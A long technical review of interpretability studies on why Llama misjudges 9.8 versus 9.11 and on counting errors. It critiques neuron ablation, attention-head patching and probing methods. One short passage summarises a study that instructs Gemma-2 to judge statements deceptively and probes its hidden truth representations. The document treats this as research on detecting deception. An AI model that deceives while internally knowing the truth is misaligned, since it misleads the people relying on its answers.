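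These experiments used units and didn't examine the number of digits after a decimal point, so they don't show that Llama prefers shorter decimals. They do show why a test needs pairs on which a shortcut and the correct method give different answers. Transluce left out such pairs, and so does *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*. It uses five pairs to check how far its repair generalises, and the shorter decimal is larger in all five.

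### Questions that would separate the explanations

The simplest addition would be pairs in which the longer number is larger, such as 9.11 and 9.1. A model that favours fewer digits will wrongly choose 9.1, so these pairs can show whether the repair has done damage. They can't show that the original error is gone, because the faulty whole-number rule also gives the correct answer, 9.11. A fair test would therefore mix them with the original pairs.

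Asking which of 9.8 and 9.11 is *smaller* would test for a different problem. If switching off the neurons only makes the model more likely to write the shorter number, accuracy on this question should fall, because the correct answer is 9.11, the longer number.

Comparing 412.8 with 412.11 could test whether the Bible matters, because no book of the Bible has a chapter 412. If the repair works as well for these numbers as for 9.8 and 9.11, it is probably not removing a specifically biblical association. If the neurons do help the model order verses, switching them off may also make it worse at identifying whether Matthew 9:12 or 9:15 comes later. Both verse numbers have two digits, so a bias towards shorter numbers wouldn't affect the answer.

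| Question | Repair removes verse order | Repair favours shorter numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Is 9.11 or 9.1 bigger? | Accuracy stays about the same | Accuracy falls |
| Is 9.8 or 9.11 smaller? | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls if the model simply tends to write the shorter number |
| Is 412.8 or 412.11 bigger? | Little or no gain | Same gain as for 9.8 and 9.11 |
| Is Matthew 9:12 or 9:15 later? | Accuracy may fall | Accuracy stays about the same |

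The results might not match either column. For example, a neuron might compare the numbers after any separator, whether in verses or version numbers. Such a neuron would help explain the original error, but switching it off would also correct the comparison of 412.8 and 412.11. That result would count against a specifically biblical explanation, but not against the broader one that the model was using a rule from the wrong kind of number. All of these tests are easy to do, since the model and its labels are public and each question takes only one run.

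### The letter r in "berry"

In a comment under Transluce's launch letter on the forum LessWrong, a user outside Transluce describes using Monitor to correct a letter-counting error. When the user asked Llama "How many rs are in berry?", it answered zero. Monitor showed clusters of neurons related to currency and Indian cities. "Rs" is a common abbreviation for rupees, so the user suppressed those neurons, and the model correctly answered two. The user had been trying for some time to correct letter-counting errors with a sparse autoencoder, and thought this repair resembled the one for 9.8 and 9.11.

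This is one anecdote about a single question. The explanation is plausible, because a lowercase "rs" with no apostrophe is an unusual way to write the plural of a letter. If that was the problem, asking how many times the letter r occurs in "berry" should help without any change to the neurons. The user doesn't report trying that wording, switching off random neurons, or testing other words.

The answer also changed from zero to two, so switching off the neurons may only have pushed the model away from answering zero, and the model may have landed on two by luck. Asking how many rs are in "bus" would test for this, since the correct answer is zero. Researchers have since studied counting errors in language models far more systematically, using many words and probes that read the count from inside the model.

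## What did a second attempt to repair the same error find?

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly picks 9.11 over 9.8 when the question comes in a chat or between "Q:" and "A:", but it answers correctly when the same question simply ends in "Answer:". Gustavo Sandoval of New York University reported this in August 2025 in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*. Switching off eight neurons failed to correct the error, but Sandoval corrected it by copying the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't.

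Sandoval also claims that any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads are enough, but this conflicts with other parts of the paper and is probably wrong. The effect of the prompt's format is more credible, and it matters for how we interpret Transluce's result.

### Three ways to ask one question

The question was always "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?", and only the text around it changed.

| Format | What surrounds the question | Wrong answers |
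|---|---|---|
| Chat | The model's official template, with markers around the user's turn | 95% or 100%, depending on the passage |
| Question and answer | "Q:" before it and "A:" on the next line | 100% |
| Plain | "Answer:" after it | 0% |

Sandoval first suspected that tokens such as "Q:" and the chat markers draw attention away from the numbers. These tokens accounted for 75.6% of layer 10's attention output in failing formats and 59.4% in the working one. But setting this share to values between 40% and 60% didn't change the answer, so Sandoval concluded that the difference was a symptom of the error, not its cause.

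Format could plausibly matter this much. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* describes a similar effect on questions that compare numbers in different notations. The prompt included one worked example, and replacing it changed Llama 2's answers considerably and those of Mistral and a distilled DeepSeek model less.

Sandoval then used the logit lens to find the layer at which the formats diverge. At layer 25, the top prediction was "9" in the plain format and "both" in the question-and-answer format, where "9" had a probability of 0.3%. Sandoval interprets this as the model committing to the correct answer in one format and hesitating in the other. But 9.8 and 9.11 both begin with the token "9", so the result shows only that the model was about to start its reply with a number, which could have been either answer.

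### Eight neurons that did not repair the error

To find neurons that might cause the error, Sandoval looked for those that the chat format activates more strongly than the plain one. Each of the 129,024 neurons in layers 7 to 15 received a score, computed at the last token of the prompt:

$$\text{score} = a_{\text{chat}} - a_{\text{plain}}$$

Sandoval fixed the eight highest-scoring neurons at the same value, from zero down to −5 in steps of 0.25, with 20 runs at each value. A second experiment used steering, which moved each neuron's activation towards its value in the plain format by up to ten times the difference between the formats.

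Steering never corrected the answer. Sandoval treats the first experiment as a failure too, but reports its results only in a graph. The paper describes a control with eight random neurons but doesn't report the outcome.

Neither experiment was likely to work. Most of the candidate neurons Sandoval lists have an activation of about 0.1 in the chat format, roughly 0.06 more than in the plain format. Setting one of these neurons to zero removes almost nothing. Setting it to −5 adds an opposite contribution about 50 times as large as the original, so it no longer tests what the neuron was doing.

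It is also unclear which prompts Sandoval compared. One appendix prints the prompt that supposedly gives the right answer as "Q: Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11? A:". Apart from a missing line break, this is the question-and-answer format, which fails every time according to the rest of the paper. Another appendix prints the plain format correctly, so this may be a slip in the write-up. But if Sandoval did use the "Q:" prompt to choose the neurons, then either both prompts produced the error and the eight neurons have no particular connection to it, or the line break alone determines whether the model gets the answer right.

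Even if we accept the failure as reported, it doesn't contradict Transluce's result with 500 neurons. Sandoval switched off far fewer neurons and chose them by a rule that would miss the ones Transluce was interested in. A neuron that responds to 9.11 as if it were a Bible verse may be equally active in both formats, which would give it a score of zero. It may also be most active at the tokens of 9.11, whereas Sandoval measured activations at the end of the prompt.

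How the experimenter chooses the neurons may matter more than how many are switched off. *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, a blog post, describes about 15 hours of research on Google's small model Gemma-2-2B-IT. The researcher used attribution to rank the 9,216 neurons in the last layer by how much they pushed the model towards the wrong answer, then switched off the top 50. Accuracy on decimal comparisons rose substantially, and the results were similar on questions that had not been used to choose the neurons.

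These questions had the form "Is a > b?", and Gemma strongly tended to answer yes. On decimals of different lengths, it was right every time the correct answer was yes, but only 15% of the time when the correct answer was no. The 50 neurons may therefore have made the word "Yes" more likely without having much to do with decimals. Still, the result suggests that a few dozen neurons can change many answers if the experimenter selects them by their effect on the answer.

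### Copying attention from a run that works

Sandoval first replaced a layer's complete state with the state from a plain-format run. At layers 23 to 28 this made the model write strings of slashes and the letters "php". Replacing only the attention output, and letting the feed-forward part respond to it, gave better results:

| Where Sandoval replaced the attention output | Result |
|---|---|
| Layers 6 to 9 | Wrong or ambiguous answer |
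| Layer 10 | Correct answer |
| Layers 11 to 28 | Wrong answer |

Replacing only the feed-forward output of layer 10 didn't fix the error. Copying in the other direction, from a failing run into a plain-format run, made the model give the wrong answer. This result makes it less likely that the repair worked merely by disturbing the model.

Sandoval concludes that layer 10's attention causes the error. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the copied output came from a run in which the model was answering the same question correctly. That output may have carried whatever the plain format contributes to the answer, and later layers could do the comparing.

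Another difficulty is that Sandoval matched the prompts by position number when copying, even though they differ in length. One prompt starts with "Q:", so every word of the question sits about two positions later in it than in the plain prompt. The procedure therefore copied output computed for one word to the position of another, which might explain why replacing complete states produced gibberish. Sandoval attributes the gibberish to different formats producing incompatible internal states.

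The paper is also inconsistent about what Sandoval copied. The main text describes copying the attention output, which contains the information the heads have moved. The instructions for reproducing the experiment describe copying the attention weights, which only determine how much each head takes from each earlier position. Copying one could work even if copying the other fails.

A drawback of this method as a practical repair is that it requires a run in which the model already answers the same question correctly, and anyone who has such a run can use its answer.

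### Are eight even-numbered heads enough?

Layer 10 has 32 attention heads, numbered 0 to 31. Sandoval reports copying every combination of even-numbered heads and, separately, every combination of odd-numbered heads. Copying any eight even heads supposedly repaired the answer every time, copying seven or fewer never did, and copying all 16 odd heads had no effect. Sandoval concludes that even heads compare numbers and odd heads do other work.

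The paper contains three incompatible accounts of how many heads the repair needs:

| Part of the paper | Heads needed |
|---|---|
| One passage of the introduction | All 32, with no partial success from any smaller set |
| Abstract and main text | Any eight even-numbered heads |
| Caption of the figure on individual heads | Any one even-numbered head |

The claim would be surprising even without these contradictions, because a head's number has no meaning inside the model. The 32 heads form eight groups of four that share some of their weights. Swapping two heads within a group, together with their own weights, gives a model that computes exactly the same thing. Training therefore has no reason to put heads of one kind in even positions. Suppose that each group happened to contain exactly two heads that compare numbers. There are six ways to place two heads in four positions, so the chance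 that they would occupy the even positions in all eight groups is

$$\left(\frac{1}{6}\right)^8 \approx \frac{1}{1{,}700{,}000}$$

A bug in the code that separates the heads seems more likely. Such a bug wouldn't necessarily affect the result for layer 10 as a whole, since copying all the heads at once doesn't require separating them.

Sandoval's explanation of why eight heads are needed also fails. It relies on five sparse autoencoder features that must all be active for a correct comparison. Each even head contributes to two or three of them, and Sandoval argues that eight heads guarantee all five features while seven guarantee only four.

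If one contributing head is enough to activate a feature, and any eight heads activate all five features, then each feature has at most seven heads that don't contribute to it. Otherwise, eight noncontributing heads would leave it inactive. A set of seven heads can therefore miss a feature only if it consists of exactly the seven that don't contribute to it, so at most five sets can miss one. There are 11,440 ways to choose seven heads out of 16, so at least 11,435 of these sets should repair the answer, but according to Sandoval, none does.

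The feature labels are no more reliable. In the main text, feature 25523 in layer 10 is labelled as detecting the question-and-answer format and is 1.53 times as active in failing runs. In an appendix, a feature 25523 in layer 13, with almost the same ratio, is labelled as processing numbers. Each layer has its own autoencoder, so two different features would share both the number and the ratio only by coincidence.

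Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, come closest to an independent check. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the predecessor of Sandoval's model, questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". They also asked each question with the two numbers swapped, which kept everything else in the same position, and copied the output of one head at a time between the two runs. Of the ten heads with the largest effects, five had even numbers and five had odd numbers, and none was in layer 10. The strongest, head 4 in layer 15, moved the model 23% of the way to the other answer. In all four Qwen models they tested, the strongest head had an odd number.

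Bhardia and colleagues' experiment isn't a replication, because they used whole numbers, which Llama compares correctly 98% of the time, and their method would miss heads that only have an effect in groups of eight. But if even-numbered heads handled number comparison in general, as Sandoval suggests, we would expect some sign of it in their results.

### One question asked a thousand times

Sandoval reports that the layer-10 repair succeeded in 1,000 out of 1,000 runs, and gives a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%. The lower end is the success rate $p$ at which 1,000 successes in a row would have a probability of only 5%:

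$$p^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.997$$

This formula assumes that each run is a new observation. But Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, so it always picked the token with the highest score. The same prompt and intervention therefore give the same answer every time, apart from rare rounding differences, and a thousand runs of one question count as one observation. With one success instead of 1,000, the formula gives a lower limit of 5%.

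The 95% error rate in the chat format is also hard to explain. At temperature 0, the rate should be either 0% or 100%. Rounding differences are unlikely to explain a rate in between, because Sandoval processed one prompt at a time.

A comparison of six model families and sizes has a similar problem. Sandoval writes that each model ran 10 times at temperature 0, so every error rate should be a multiple of 10%. Five of the 12 rates are not, including 85% for one Gemma model and 25% for Mistral-7B. The procedure in the paper can't have produced these figures, so they aren't reliable evidence of which models make the error.

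The test of head combinations also has too many runs for the reported computing time. There are 65,535 combinations of even heads and as many of odd heads, so 50 runs of each would make about 6.6 million runs. Sandoval puts the computing time for the whole project at four to five hours on one A100 graphics processor. The processor has to read the model's 16 GB of weights for every token, which it can do about 120 times per second. Even if each answer were a single token, 6.6 million runs would take about 15 hours.

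One run per combination would have fitted into the available time and been enough at temperature 0. The mistake may therefore be in the description of the test, but a reader can't tell which combinations Sandoval ran.

### Five pairs of numbers

More questions would have been much more informative than more runs. Sandoval tried five pairs:

| Pair | Plain format | Question-and-answer format | After the repair |
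|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Correct | Correct | No repair needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Correct | Correct | No repair needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Correct | Correct | No repair needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Wrong |

Only two pairs showed the error, and the repair corrected one of them. Sandoval nevertheless writes that the repair succeeds whenever the error appears, and reports success on 80% of the pairs. That figure counts the three pairs that needed no repair as successes.

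The results suggest that the repair failed on 10.9 and 10.11 because there was no correct run to copy from. The model's answer to this question was unclear even in the plain format. Sandoval suggests instead that the model splits two-digit numbers into tokens differently, but "10" is a single token in Llama, just as "9" is.

The model compared three of the five pairs correctly. Both failures involve a number ending in .11, and none of the other pairs does. Five pairs are too few to establish a pattern, but this one would be easy to check. A general confusion with dates or Bible verses wouldn't explain it, because 8.12 can also be a date or a verse, and the model compared it correctly with 8.7 in a format where it fails on 9.11.

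The order of the numbers could matter as well. The larger number comes first in both failing pairs, so a repair that made the model favour the first number would also have corrected 9.8 and 9.11. Asking whether "9.11 or 9.8" is bigger would test for this. In the experiments with worked examples, *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* found that OLMo 2, another open model, slightly favoured the second number whichever example it saw.

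### Changing the format instead of the model

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* appeared on 26 August 2025, and there seems to be no later version, published reply or replication. NYU Tandon's summary, *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, makes stronger claims than the paper. It reports a 60% improvement in accuracy and states that the repair doesn't affect overall performance. In the paper, 60% is the share of the attention pattern that Sandoval had to replace for the repair to work, and the paper includes no test of overall performance.

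Sandoval also suggests that using only eight heads for numerical tasks would reduce the computation in attention by 75%. The experiment doesn't support this, because the other 24 heads in layer 10 and all the heads in the other 31 layers kept running.

The effect of format on the original question is the finding most likely to hold up. It doesn't depend on the neuron scores or the numbering of the heads, and anyone with a copy of the model can check it by running three prompts. It is unknown how far the effect extends beyond 9.8 and 9.11, since in no other pair was the plain format clearly right and the question-and-answer format wrong.

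Transluce raised accuracy to 76% by switching off neurons. For comparison, someone could ask the same questions in the plain format with every neuron left on. If accuracy exceeded 76%, changing the prompt would be the better way to get correct answers, though the neurons might still help to explain why the other formats fail.

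## Does the model hold the right answer while it gives the wrong one?

Switching off neurons removes part of a model's computation and adds no information about the question. If the model then answers a wide range of questions correctly, the rest of the network must be computing the right answers. It therefore matters whether a model that gives a wrong answer has also computed the right one.

In the toy model, the scores without neuron B were 2.8 for "8" and 1.7 for "11". The rest of the network favoured the right answer, but B outweighed it. We can call such an answer blocked. The answer would instead be missing if nothing in the network depended on which number is larger. Switching off B might still make the model write "8" in that case, but only because of some other bias, which would lead to wrong answers on other questions.

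A model can also fail to compute an answer in one run even though it is able to. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly picks 9.8 over 9.11 when the prompt ends in "Answer:", but in the chat format it may never compare the two numbers. If an early neuron prevents the comparison, switching off that neuron could let later layers carry it out.

The residual stream may also contain the right answer in a form that doesn't affect the scores of the possible replies. In that case, no neurons are outweighing the answer, so there are none to switch off.

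| State of the right answer | What a probe should find | Effect of switching off neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't compute it | No better than chance | Correct only by luck |
| The model computes it for other prompts but not for this one | No better than chance on this prompt | May help if the neurons act before the comparison |
| Other components outweigh it | The right answer | Should help |
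| It has no effect on the scores | The right answer | Little or none |

### Comparing 5.7 × 10² with 580

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner asked seven open models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. They also trained a probe on each model's residual stream at the last token of the question, where the model begins its answer. On 1,600 new questions, the probe for Llama identified the larger number 94.81% of the time, while Llama's own answers were right 55.06% of the time, not much better than guessing.

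This comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on 8,000 questions with known answers, while the model was given one worked example. All the models improved with up to five examples, but the small ones stayed near chance when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other. A fairer comparison would be between the probe and a model fine-tuned (trained further) on the same 8,000 questions.

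| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers before fine-tuning | 55.06% | 57.33% |
| Probe | 94.81% | 96.44% |
| Model's answers after fine-tuning | 96.44% | 91.61% |
| Same, with a probe loss | 95.81% | 94.83% |

The probe loss is an extra training objective that penalises the model when a probe on one of its late layers can't tell which number is larger. It helped most models but not Llama, which got 10 more questions wrong out of 1,600, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

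Most of the gap disappears once the model and the probe are trained on the same data. The answer may already have been present, with fine-tuning connecting it to the output, or the 8,000 examples may have taught the model a comparison that it didn't make before. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't alter the internal states of a running model to see whether its answers changed, so they can't say how the model uses the information.

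Llama's probe may also be reading something simpler than size. Yuchi and colleagues generated their pairs separately for each length from two to nine digits. If both numbers in a pair have the same length, and every number of that length is equally likely, the first digits differ in eight pairs out of nine. A probe that read only which first digit was larger, and guessed when they were equal, would score

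$$\frac{8}{9} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{9} = \frac{17}{18} \approx 94.4\%$$

Comparing only the first digits gives an accuracy very close to the 94.8% that Llama's probe achieved. Llama's result could therefore come from first digits alone, which wouldn't help with 9.8 and 9.11 because both start with 9. The probes for four other models scored between 96% and 99%, so those models probably contain more than a comparison of first digits.

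### Why did Transluce find so many errors?

Yuchi and colleagues report in a footnote to the same paper that models compare numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. Transluce measured 55% for Llama on pairs such as 9.8 and 9.11, which also share a notation. The prompt format probably doesn't explain the difference, because Yuchi and colleagues used "Q:" and "A:", the format in which Sandoval found that Llama always got 9.8 and 9.11 wrong. The worked example in Yuchi and colleagues' prompt may have helped, but the choice of numbers seems more important.

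The footnote doesn't describe the pairs. If they resemble the rest of the data, they almost never contain the difficulty that Transluce was testing. In one version of the data, every number is whole before one of each pair goes into scientific notation. In the other, each number has two to nine digits before the decimal point and up to four after it. A model can compare two such numbers without looking at the decimals unless the digits before the point are identical. If the numbers are random, this happens in one pair out of 90 for two-digit whole parts, one out of 900 for three-digit ones, and so on. Averaged over the eight lengths, the share is

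$$\frac{1}{8}\left(\frac{1}{90} + \frac{1}{900} + \dots\right) \approx 0.0015$$

or two or three questions in a test of 1,600. In Transluce's test, the whole parts were identical in all 1,280 questions. A model could therefore fail on every pair like 9.8 and 9.11 and still score almost 100% on numbers like those of Yuchi and colleagues.

The two results are compatible, so the probe results provide little evidence about the decimal error. They show that Llama's internal state can contain a correct comparison that its answer doesn't reflect, but not whether it contains one for 9.8 and 9.11.

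### Counting apples

If an answer is blocked, we should be able to find what is blocking it. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, tried to do this for counting errors. The models had to count the word "apple" in a prompt that listed it ten times. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 14. Two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

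Venkatesh trained probes to read the count from the last token of the prompt. In the 1B Llama model, the readings explained over 99% of the variation in the true counts at every layer. In the 3B model, they explained over 99% in the early and middle layers but 93% at the end. But each probe was trained on only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 apples, and every extra apple also made the prompt one token longer, so the probes may have been reading the prompt's length. Adding unrelated text of varying length before the list would show whether the probes were reading length.

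Venkatesh applied the logit lens before and after each part of each layer to find where the wrong answer came from. In the 1B model, the feed-forward block of layer 14 of 16 changed the provisional answer from 12 to 8. Venkatesh concludes that this block overwrites a correct count. However, the provisional answer just before the block was 12 for every list length shown from 8 words to 15, so the block replaced one fixed number with another. If the model had the correct count, it wasn't in a form that the logit lens can detect.

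Venkatesh then removed the block's output. In the 3B model, where the corresponding block is in layer 26, one version of the test set the output to zero and the other replaced it with its average on lists of different words.

| Apples in the list | 1B, unmodified | 1B, block zeroed | 3B, block zeroed | 3B, block averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
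| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In the 1B model, zeroing the block corrected none of the wrong answers and made the model get eight apples wrong, the only count it had gotten right. The block clearly affects the output, but removing it didn't reveal a correct count.

The 3B model gave the right count for 8, 9 and 11 apples when Venkatesh replaced the block's output with its average. Only the answer for 11 is clearly a repair, since Venkatesh says the model's accuracy collapses at ten. The other three answers were each off by only one. The average is the same whatever the number of apples, so it can't supply the count. The rise in the answers from 8 to 14 must come from the rest of the model, which therefore contains at least a rough count that the block normally outweighs. This is better evidence of a blocked answer than the probe, because it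 concerns what the model writes.

The intervention replaced the output of a whole feed-forward block, which has thousands of neurons, so it doesn't show whether changing a handful of them would be enough. Changing the prompt was an easier way to get the right answer. The 3B model answered 10 when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the ten apples, and also when the prompt asked "how many" instead of asking for the number of times. Venkatesh tested these changes only on lists of ten, so they may not work for other lengths. No separator corrected the 1B model.

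### Counting letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied a task closer to the "berry" anecdote. They gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was one, two or three, each equally often. Most models were right about a third of the time, as they would be by guessing, while the versions trained for chat reached around 40%.

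Linear probes did much better, recovering the letter count at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy at most layers. The test words weren't in the probes' training data, so the probes can't have memorised them. Prompt length is also an unlikely explanation, because many words with the same number of tokens contain different numbers of a given letter. The probes' accuracy didn't depend on whether the model went on to answer correctly.

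The probes had an easier task than the models in one respect. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter and included a count, starting from zero, only if they could find 1,000 words with that count. Few words contain two q's, so the probe for q may only have had to distinguish zero from one, in which case guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy on words that contain the letter one, two or three times would be easier to compare with the models' answers.

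Some of the information also fails to reach the last token of the prompt, where the model answers. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was below 80% at that token, compared with over 90% in the early layers when the probe counted letters within single tokens. When the researchers looked for attention heads that carry the count from the word to the end of the prompt, they found only weak effects scattered over many heads. For some questions, then, the answer may be present at the word but missing at the end of the prompt, in which case switching off neurons there can't restore it.

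Datta and colleagues place more emphasis on the last layers. Using the logit lens, they measured how much more probability the model gave its chosen answer than the right one. The final layer raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 points in Llama-3.2-3B. The feed-forward block produced nearly all of the effect in Llama, while attention also contributed in Qwen. The researchers call these components "negative circuits" and conclude that they suppress the correct answer.

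The measurement covered about 100 questions per model, all of which the model had answered wrongly. Selecting only wrong answers makes any component that supports the model's usual answer look like a suppressor. Qwen almost always answers "1", so a component that always favours "1" will work against the right answer when the count is two or three, though it will support it when the count is one. Such a fixed preference could still block a correct count. One could test this by removing the preference and measuring accuracy on all three counts together. Accuracy well above a third would mean that the model had been using the count. Datta and colleagues didn't test this or any other repair.

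Their results also make it more plausible that Llama corrected its "berry" answer by luck. Most of the chat models alternated between answering one and two. If Llama also alternated after the user suppressed the neurons for currency and Indian cities, it would have had a good chance of giving the right answer, two, without counting.

### When the answer has no effect on the scores

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, explains counting errors without any suppression. If a model represents a higher count by adding a vector $c$ to its state, the score of a digit $w$ with vocabulary vector $e_w$ changes by

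$$e_w \cdot c = \lVert e_w \rVert\, \lVert c \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. At 90 degrees the cosine is zero, and the count has no direct effect on the digit's score, however accurately a probe can read it.

Garcia tested this mainly on Qwen3-8B, with passages that mention cats and ask how many there are. Passage length and the number of other animals varied independently of the number of cats, so prompt length is a less likely explanation than in Venkatesh's test. A probe on the last token explained over 99% of the variation in the count. The cosine between the count direction and the digits' vectors was at most 0.032 at any layer, about what random directions would give. The cosine was about three times as large for information that the model does write out.

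Garcia then tried two repairs that changed weights. Retraining only the vocabulary vectors of the digits 1 to 9 raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose one of those digits. When it could write anything, accuracy was 0%, because other tokens such as spaces and line breaks outscored the digits. Training 7.67 million added weights in the attention heads raised accuracy from 7.2% to 83.1% when the model could write anything. So the vocabulary vectors were only part of the problem, and the attention heads also had to put the count into a form that later steps could use.

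A right angle between the count and the digits isn't enough to cause errors, though. Later layers can change the form of information, so a model may represent the count this way in an early layer and still answer correctly. Garcia reports the same bottleneck for simple addition, where the unmodified model chose the right digit 93.3% of the time. How often the model miscounts also depends heavily on the prompt and the scoring method. In free writing, the unmodified model's accuracy ranged from 0.1% to 38.8%.

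In *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues also attribute errors in counting up to nine to the step that turns the model's state into scores. If this explanation is right, searching for neurons to switch off is the wrong way to fix these errors. The explanation fits Venkatesh's result for the 1B model, where removing the late block uncovered nothing, better than the 3B result.

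### Does the model use what a probe can read?

The main objection to all these probe results is that a probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. In one test in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), a much simpler network learned a task for which a certain property of the input was random noise. A probe could still recover that property from the network's internal state well above chance. Networks with less internal capacity did equally well on the task but retained less of the irrelevant property.

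In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found the same separation in a network that makes no errors when counting black shapes in images. The network divides each image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from a single patch containing a shape. But when Huang and Chang copied such a patch's state from an image with two shapes into a run on an image with one, the network still answered "one". In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, yet copying the patch changed the answer to "two". A probe can therefore miss information that the network uses, and it can also find information that the network does not use.

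*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives another example, from language models that complete sequences of brackets. Probes could read three properties of the sequence, including how deeply the brackets were nested. Removing the directions for two of them had almost no effect on performance. Only the third, the most recent bracket still open, mattered for the task, as the paper shows by cutting the attention link to that bracket.

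The separation is less complete in a larger language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements deceptively, and studied a probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features the probe relied on most. Some of these also had a strong estimated influence on the model's answer, and removing 28 of them changed 12.2% of answers on new statements. Removing 28 features that mattered only to the probe changed 8.5%, and removing 28 random features changed 1%.

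Removing even the influential features didn't raise the model's accuracy above its original 40%. In Tiwari and colleagues' test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. These features affect the answer, but removing them mostly biased the model towards "False".

Even when a model holds the right information, using it to correct the model's answers may be hard. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to assess 400 medical cases. It recognised 65 of the 144 that were dangerous. A probe of the model's internal activations ranked a random dangerous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time. The best attempt to steer the model corrected 19 of the 79 dangerous cases it had missed, but made it miss 4 it had recognised.

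Basu and colleagues interpret this as near-perfect knowledge that current methods can't bring into the output. But the probe may have relied partly on who wrote each case. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, of which 132 were dangerous. The other 200 were real patient messages, of which only 12 were dangerous. A probe that only distinguished the physician's writing from the patients' would rank about 83% of pairs correctly without any medical knowledge. Testing the probe separately on each half would show how much of its success came from recognising danger.

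A test on 9.8 and 9.11 would need the same care. It would also have to include pairs such as 9.11 and 9.1, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by reading which number has fewer digits. If a probe passed this test, the next step would be to switch off the 500 Bible-verse neurons and read the model's state again. If the probe finds the right answer both before and after, and only the model's written answer changes, the neurons were probably outweighing a comparison the model had already made. If the probe fails until the neurons are off, they were interfering with the comparison itself.

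## Can changing one or two neurons repair a failure?

Nobody has shown how the Bible-verse neurons influence a comparison of decimals. Researchers understand another failure much better. Some models drift into unrelated text when asked to repeat one word many times. In one example, LLaMA-1 goes from repeating "poem" to describing the United States in the 19th century. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the problem to one or two neurons in each of four open models.

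### How the first token gets a special state

In most language models, many attention heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. This token is called an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two competing explanations. One is that a head's attention weights must add up to one, so the sink receives the weight when the head needs no information from earlier tokens. The other is that the model uses the sink to store information for later. Under either explanation, models depend on the sink. When a program for long texts drops the first few tokens from memory, the model's predictions become far worse, and keeping four of them restores the quality.

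The sink starts in the first attention layer. A token can take information only from itself and from earlier tokens, and a head's output at position $i$ is a weighted average of the vectors $u_j$ that these tokens supply:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, u_j, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

In LLaMA-2, the heads of this layer mostly attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no others to attend to, so its output is $u_1$, while later tokens get a mixture. Yona and colleagues found that this difference is clear enough for a single neuron in the first feed-forward layer to separate first tokens from all others.

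In the next layer, one or two neurons respond to the mark by adding a very large vector to the first token's state. Yona and colleagues call them sink neurons. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how the vector gets so large. A Llama neuron multiplies two quantities, each of which depends on how well the state $x$ matches an input vector. In these neurons the two input vectors are nearly parallel to the same direction $s$, so the activation is roughly

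$$a(x) \approx c\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

where $c$ is a constant. A state that matches $s$ ten times as well therefore produces a hundred times the activation. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, measured the result in LLaMA-2-7B. The largest entry in the residual stream was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2.

Before each attention layer, the model rescales every token's state to a fixed length. A few huge entries dominate the first token's state, so rescaling shrinks its other entries to almost nothing and leaves nearly the same vector whatever the word. Later heads can learn to attend to that vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the whole vocabulary of seven models and found that over 98% of tokens produced the huge entries when placed first, but rarely did in later positions.

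Sinks can form in other ways. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with a different kind of normalisation, the huge entries largely disappeared but the sinks remained. In ordinary Llama models, though, the huge entries appear before the sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that sinks consistently appear in the layers after the huge entries.

### Mistaking a repeated word for a first token

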